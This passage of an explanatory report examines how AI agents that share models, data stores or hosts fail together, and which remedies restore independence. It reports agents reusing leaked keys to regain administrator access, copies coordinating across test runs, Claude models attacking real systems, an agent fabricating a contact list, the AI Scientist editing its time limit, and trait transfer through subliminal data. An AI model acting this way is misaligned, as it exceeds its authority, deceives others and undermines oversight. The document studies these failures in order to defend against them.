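The shared service exposed many workloads to the same compromise, but to be affected, each would have had to fetch the altered item while it was there. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Counting everything that depends on a compromised tool gives the largest possible failure domain, but the actual damage may be much smaller.

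The shared store also let one group of agents help another without communicating directly. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found secret keys and code that earlier activity had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. These agents were running on a different unreleased model, so changing the model had not made the tests independent.

Agents can use a public workspace in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access during security tests. According to Anderson, copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and some used accounts that other copies had created. OpenAI's agents behaved similarly. Anderson suspects that both companies train agents to work together in similar ways, but Anthropic had not confirmed this.

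### Influence through innocuous-looking data

Anyone who inspects the shared store can see a message or a stolen key, but data can also carry an influence that a reader would not notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

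Harmful traits also passed from one model to another through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models, but it occurred between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which started from the same weights (the values adjusted during training). A firm therefore cannot always tell from two models' names whether they are related closely enough for this to happen.

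A simplified calculation explains why the common starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with identical weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J measures how the output responds to small changes in the weights. Training the student to copy that output moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, multiply the move by Δ:

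Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so a small training step never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The calculation doesn't apply if the two models start with different weights, because a weight change that makes one model favour owls may not have that effect on the other.

This matters when firms train agents on other agents' work. If the purchasing firm trained its reviewer on contracts from a writer with the same base model, the reviewer could pick up the writer's bad habits even if someone had removed every contract that showed them. Reading the contracts without training on them is less risky in this respect. In the owl experiment, a model that was shown the numbers but not trained on them did not pick up the preference.

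Anderson raises a similar concern about the Hugging Face incident. Some OpenAI models took part in the message boards during training, and accounts of the incident will probably enter the training data of future models. If a model with that experience also writes training data for its successors, some of the behaviour might survive filtering. Anderson does not expect a large effect from one incident.

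Researchers have also studied how harmful ideas spread between agents as they work. In Anderson's summary, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that this risk is currently easy to mitigate. Anderson adds that this may be partly because the kinds of ideas that would catch on among real agents are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The agents at OpenAI had a strong reason to listen to one another because they were stuck on the same kind of problem.

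Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied how harmful influence spreads through subliminal associations, in messages that may contain nothing obviously harmful. Anderson expects this to be much harder to filter or monitor. A filter that looks for dangerous instructions could stop an open call to cheat, but would have little to detect in such a message.

Deliberate attacks can work across different base models, but their success rates vary widely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that attack text developed on open models succeeded on 66% of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2.

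### The same failure in tests that never met

Four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models show a common cause more clearly, because they did not depend on agents persuading one another. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were all built by the same outside company. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

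Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The configuration error gave the models access to real targets, and these tendencies made them more likely to attack. Correcting either the error or the tendencies could have prevented a break-in, but only a change to the models would help in the next test with a different configuration error.

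The incidents involved more than one Claude model, including an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. A firm that replaced one Claude model with another might therefore have kept the same weakness. All four tests, like OpenAI's, ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that these incidents involved six runs. That is about one run in 23,500. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incident as serious.

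These totals do not measure how often the models attack when they can. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower mainly because Anthropic searched so many transcripts of other kinds. To estimate how often the models attack when they can, a firm would need to know how many runs had a real connection and a reachable target, and in how many of those the model left the target alone.

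The four incidents also all came from one supplier's tests and one developer's models, so they are not independent evidence. If the supplier had configured its tests correctly, all four might have gone unrecorded without any change in how the models behave. Similarly, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence that a very large group can fail together, but they count as one incident.

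Incident reports can show that such failures happen, and sometimes how, but they are a poor guide to how often, partly because they include only failures that someone noticed. Hugging Face detected an intruder, and an alarm at OpenAI led investigators to the same agents. But if the purchasing firm's writing and reviewing agents misread the same payment clause, no alarm goes off, and the records show only that two agents checked the contract.

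## When sharing is worth its risks, and what restores independence

The purchasing firm could give its writer, reviewer and approver different models, document stores and cloud providers. It would then have more suppliers to pay, more sets of instructions to test and more disagreements to settle. Some of that separation is worth the extra expense and work, but sharing also has advantages.

### The case for sharing

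One strong model can be more accurate than a varied group of weaker ones. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.4, a majority vote of three agents that each erred on 10% of tasks was wrong on 5.68% of them. A single model that errs on 5% is more accurate and needs one call instead of three, but relying on it leaves the firm more exposed to outages and break-ins.

Sharing a model makes errors easier to fix. If a firm's only model misreads a payment term, the firm can write one correction, test it once and give it to every agent. With five models, it has to check which ones have the flaw and whether the correction works on each. A bad update spreads just as easily, so a firm might update its reviewing agent a week after its writing agent.

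Common standards help agents understand one another. Reid and colleagues imagine two agents at an electricity company. One reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer in danger of failing. The other takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a later report for the Australian government, cites a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents.

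One recommendation is for agents to pass work on in forms with fixed fields. For example, a travel-booking agent that receives a free-text request for a flight to Sydney might guess the departure airport and book the wrong flight. With a form, it would see that the departure field was empty and ask. Agents on different models can use the same form, so a firm can standardise how its agents communicate without running them all on the same model.

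### Why firms converge on one supplier

Competing firms can all adopt the same algorithm for good reasons and end up worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two employers that each hire one person from the same pool. Each employer either ranks the candidates itself or buys a ranking from a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

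Suppose there are three candidates, worth €200,000, €100,000 and nothing to either employer. In the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking φ times less likely. An employer using its own judgement (φ = 2) ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm (φ = 2.15) does so 59.5% of the time. The table gives the average value of an employer's hire, in thousands of euros.

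| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own judgement | 124.1 | 123.0 |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 127.2 | 123.3 |

An employer gains by using the algorithm whether or not its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 123.3 on average, less than the 124.1 each would get if neither did. The employer that chooses first gains about 3.7 from the more accurate ranking, while the one that chooses second loses about 5.4 because it has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own ranking would have given it another chance to notice a good candidate the first employer missed.

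The combined loss is only 0.7%, and it disappears if the algorithm is slightly more accurate. With φ = 2.3, the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61.6% of the time, and both employers get 125.0 by using it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in the Mallows model there is always some level of accuracy at which both employers choose the algorithm and end up worse off. They report a loss of about 4% in an example with a different model of error, and none in another model.

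Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the harm is limited for any number of firms, because an equilibrium achieves at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by being the only one to change its source of advice. Some of the people hired in the best arrangement would already have been hired in the equilibrium by firms that chose earlier. If these people account for at least half the best arrangement's value, the equilibrium already includes that half. Otherwise, more than half the value comes from people who would still be available when their firm's turn came. Firms could have made hires at least that good, on average, by switching to the advice they use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, their equilibrium hires must already be at least as good.

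Either way, the equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible total. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than wrongly. If there is no limit on how biased the sources can be, the loss can also grow without limit.

Job applicants may prefer that firms share a ranking algorithm. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model many firms with a fixed number of jobs between them. If all firms use one score, an applicant who passes at one firm passes at all of them and can take the job they like best, whereas with independent scores they may pass only at a firm they like less. The same number of people find work either way, so applicants are better off on average with the shared score.

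A shared score leaves the firms and some strong applicants worse off, because one bad error shuts a good applicant out everywhere. When firms score independently, a good applicant whom one firm underrates will probably impress another. As the number of firms grows, they hire almost exclusively the best applicants, provided that very large scoring errors are rare enough. However, independent scoring favours people who can send many applications.

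Together, these models explain how a monoculture can arise without anyone choosing it: each firm buys the best product available, and many of the people affected have no reason to complain. A firm that notices the problem cannot solve it alone. In the example with two employers, an employer that gives up the algorithm falls from 123.3 to 123.0 if its rival keeps using it.

A firm bears most of the harm when its own writer and reviewer agents make the same mistake, so it has a reason to pay for variety. It has much less reason to care that its competitors use the same model.

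### Different base models

A second model helps if it tends to fail on different tasks from the first. In the experiments on pairs of agents, changing one agent's model reduced joint failures, but most remained. Models from different developers also often share errors. The firm should therefore choose a reviewer by testing which of the writer's errors it catches.

Running agents on different models also does little to stop them from accepting one another's claims. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four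 days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who created the file, and from what evidence, might have helped more than adding another model.

A second model requires another supplier contract and another set of tests, and it may be a weaker agent. A weaker agent does less harm as a reviewer than as an equal voter, because a mistaken objection leads to a second look, while a mistaken vote can overturn a right answer. Second looks still take time, though. If the firm handles 400 contracts a day and the reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of them, someone has to re-examine 40 contracts a day.

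### Why a new prompt or temperature does little

Raising the temperature makes a model's output more random but does not improve its judgement. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. If a wrong reading is four times as likely as the right one at T = 1, it is still twice as likely at T = 2. A vote over enough samples would choose the wrong reading at either temperature.

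Suppose a model answers with a single word to choose between two readings of a clause. At a sampling temperature of T = 1, it is wrong 80% of the time on the hardest 10% of clauses and 2% of the time on the rest. At T = 2, it is wrong 66.7% of the time on the hardest clauses and 12.5% of the time on the rest.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent errs | 9.8% | 17.9% |
| Two agents both err | 6.4% | 5.9% |
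| Correlation between their errors | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| A very large vote errs | 10% | 10% |

The correlation falls sharply, mainly because the agents make new, random mistakes on easy clauses, but they fail together almost as often as before. A firm should therefore not judge a remedy by correlation alone. This pattern may also help explain why the paper on the Six Sigma Agent reported a much lower correlation after varying the temperature. In longer answers the temperature affects every word, so the results are harder to predict.

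Changing the prompt can give the model a missing fact or point it to a neglected clause, but it does not change what the model learned in training. In the study of programming-contest problems, voting helped little more when the programs came from different kinds of prompt than when they came from the same kind.

Prompts are more useful against conformity. Reid and colleagues suggest having one agent argue the opposite case, or asking each agent to reconsider its position before it sees the next round of opinions. Small differences in prompts can also spread agents across two equally sensible choices, as the random numbers did for some models in the server experiment. These methods are unlikely to correct a misreading that every copy of a model shares.

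### Different information and assignments

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer can still catch the writer's errors if it has new evidence. Suppose the writer copies a delivery date from an old email. A reviewer that sees only the draft can't tell that the date is outdated, but one that also reads the supplier's current offer can compare the two. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi for the point that a stage that adds no relevant information only reprocesses shared evidence, and may lose details in the handoff.

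Different methods can still fail together when they work from the same data. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a study of three-part systems that screened computer networks for intrusions and patients for the risk of returning to hospital. The systems combined different kinds of conventional machine learning and used no language models. The parts made joint errors 3.53 times as often as they would have if they had failed independently, and 57.2% of errors occurred when the parts agreed. Some cases may have been hard for every method, so new data would not necessarily have removed all the extra joint errors.

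Giving agents different assignments can also help. For example, the reviewer could calculate the total price from the supplier's offer before it sees the writer's figure. Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend hiding other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own.

The gain depends on agents sharing what they know, and groups running on most models did this badly in the hidden-profile experiments. The firm could require each agent to list the facts behind its decision in a fixed field. But sharing more can expose private data. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which older models were told to protect private information but leaked it in roughly 40% of their summaries of meetings with several parties.

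### Separate hosting and tools

Separate hosts keep a group available only if one agent can take over another's work. In the earlier example, moving three interchangeable agents from one shared host to three separate ones cut the time with no agent available from 9.9 hours a year to 1.2. If each such hour costs the firm €2,000, the move saves about €17,400 a year. It is worthwhile if the extra hosting, copies of data and practice at switching over cost less than that.

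The firm also has to check where its suppliers get their computing capacity. The outages of 3 September 2026 showed that competing model providers may rent it in the same place.

Tools need a separate account for each agent, as well as separate machines, to contain break-ins and let investigators tell which agent acted. These accounts take more work to maintain, and someone has to close them when an agent is retired. For critical data, the firm can compare two sources, such as exchange rates from two banks, but this will not help if both banks get their rates from the same supplier.

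### Checks that use no language model

Ordinary code can check a contract without sharing a language model's tendencies. A rule can reject any contract that exceeds €20,000, lacks a delivery date or has a total that does not match its quantities and prices. Such rules take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they cover only what someone thought to write down. If the agents use last year's limit of €50,000 and a programmer copies it into the rule, the rule will not catch their error.

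People can catch problems that nobody anticipated, but not as fast as agents work. Checking 400 contracts a day at three minutes each would take a person 20 hours, while checking only the riskiest 10% would take two. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that people who approve a stream of mostly correct work begin to trust it and stop looking closely. They recommend limiting each reviewer's load and planting known errors to measure how many the reviewer catches.

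Many firms send a case to a person only when their agents disagree, which misses the errors all the agents share. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or unfamiliar case as a possible warning. Agreement is normal on routine work, so the firm could check a random sample there instead. Checking 5% of the 360 less risky contracts would add 18 contracts a day and take just under an hour.

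### Limits on what one agent can reach

Limiting what agents can access reduces the damage from an error but doesn't make errors less correlated. In 2025, Reid and colleagues advised organisations to focus on controlling what an agent can do, as they already do with employees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists least privilege as the first of ten principles, meaning that each agent should have only the access it needs. It adds that practices for multi-agent systems are still developing.

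The system has to check permission when an agent acts. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buying agent with a $20,000 limit, which its owner corrects to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

The agent must also be unable to change the limit. According to an account quoted in Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, the AI Scientist, a system that runs its own research, sometimes tried to edit its code to extend a time limit when its experiments ran too long.

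A spending limit on each agent may give little protection when agents fail together. If 100 agents can each spend €1,000 a day, one shared mistake can cost €100,000 before anyone intervenes. The firm also needs a limit on their combined spending. It could pause all purchases at €20,000 and accept that this would delay some legitimate orders on an unusually busy day.

### A penalty for failing together

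The Ethereum blockchain already penalises some joint failures more heavily than isolated ones. Its validators are computers that check transactions and vote on which records to accept. Each validator's owner deposits a stake of at least 32 ether, the network's currency. If a validator signs contradictory votes, the network expels it and takes part of its stake, which is known as slashing.

Ethereum's documentation calls one part of this fine the correlation penalty. The network adds up all the stake belonging to validators slashed within a period of about 36 days. Each of them then loses a share of its own stake equal to three times that total's share of all the stake in the network, up to everything it has:

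penalty = own stake × min(1, 3 × slashed stake / total stake)

If the slashed validators hold 1% of all stake, each one with 32 ether loses 3% of it, or 0.96 ether. If they hold 10%, each loses 9.6 ether, and if they hold a third or more, each loses all 32. Each also pays a small initial fine. Validator owners therefore have a reason to avoid software that many others use, since a bug that makes them all sign contradictory votes would cost each of them far more than an isolated fault.

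The rule applies even if no one proves that the failures had a common cause. It does not apply to validators that are merely offline, which pay smaller penalties. These penalties begin to grow when more than a third of the network, measured by stake, is offline and the network can no longer finalise its records.

A large organisation could use the same idea by charging departments more for a model as more of the organisation's critical work depends on it. The charge would have to reflect possible losses, because otherwise a department might pay for a second model that makes the same mistakes.

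### What the guidance recommends

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues mainly covers finding and analysing risks. It suggests checking whether agents share a base model, training data or instructions, then measuring how similar their answers are and how often they disagree. It warns that these measures can mislead, because two agents may express the same idea in different words. It also argues that standardising on one model across a government or multinational company may look cautious while exposing the whole organisation to a single flaw.

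The August 2026 report focuses more on remedies and who can apply them. A firm can choose the models its own agents use, but it cannot see which models its suppliers and customers use unless an agreement requires them to disclose them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in its summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), that none of the failures in the report is entirely new, but that agents make them faster and larger and leave people fewer chances to intervene.

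*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents that share a base model or tools may fail together, but says that evidence from deployed systems is limited. The Australian report of August 2026 also finds that real data on agent failures is scarce, partly because companies fear for their reputations. Its recommendations therefore rest largely on experiments, practice in other fields and reasoning about how agents work.

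The three reports agree on the danger, but their findings are not independent. Largely the same team at Gradient Institute wrote both Australian reports, and the institute says that the international report cited its work. The institute's later publications, the August report and *Scaling Sameness*, also make the same slip. Both present the finding that models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time as coming from a study of more than 350 models, but the figure came from the smaller of the study's two leaderboards, which covered 71 models.

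### How an organisation can check its own agents

The first step is to list what each agent depends on. Suppose the purchasing firm has already made some changes.

| | Writer | Reviewer | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model A | Model B | Model A |
| Purchasing rules | Shared store | Shared store | Own copy |
| Account in the contract system | Account 1 | Account 1 | Account 2 |
| Cloud region | North | North | North |

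Repeated entries within a row show where agents could fail together. The list should also record where each item comes from, because entries that look different can depend on the same thing. The approver's copy of the rules gives no protection against an error in the original, and models A and B may run in the same data centre.

Next, the firm should record which agents were wrong on each contract, which were unavailable and which never saw it. To compare the agents' judgement, it can give all three the same old contracts separately and have a person establish the right answers. The sample should include contracts that every agent approved, or the record will miss errors they share.

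The firm can then estimate n_eff, the effective number of independent agents. Suppose each agent errs on 50 of 500 contracts, and any two agents both err on 23. The individual error rate is 10% and the joint rate is 4.6%, so the correlation is (0.046 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.4, and n_eff is about 1.7.

The estimate is rough even with 500 contracts. Taking the individual error rates as given, a joint count of 23 is consistent with a true joint rate from about 2.8% to 6.4%, which corresponds to an n_eff from roughly 2.1 down to 1.4. If errors are rare, the firm will need many more contracts or a sample of unusually difficult ones, though results from difficult contracts may not apply to ordinary work. The firm should also count how often all three agents fail, which n_eff does not show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the effective diversity of agent groups, and how to increase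 it, as an open research question.

Finally, the firm should test the system with one shared component disabled. It can start with a copy that cannot send real contracts, and block the copy's access to model A for an hour. The writer and approver should stop, and no contract should go out unapproved. If any does, the firm has found a dangerous default that its list of dependencies would not have shown. Once the copy passes, the firm can repeat the test on the live system at a quiet time, with staff ready to restore access.

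A component that gives wrong answers needs a different test. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report recommends introducing corrupted outputs, delayed replies and contradictory results from tools, then measuring whether the system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. The purchasing firm could put last year's spending limit into the shared store and submit a contract for €30,000. If all three agents approve it, a fixed rule with its own source for the limit would probably help more than a fourth agent. The firm should repeat these tests whenever it changes a model or supplier, and periodically even when it changes nothing, because its suppliers may have moved to a common host without telling it.
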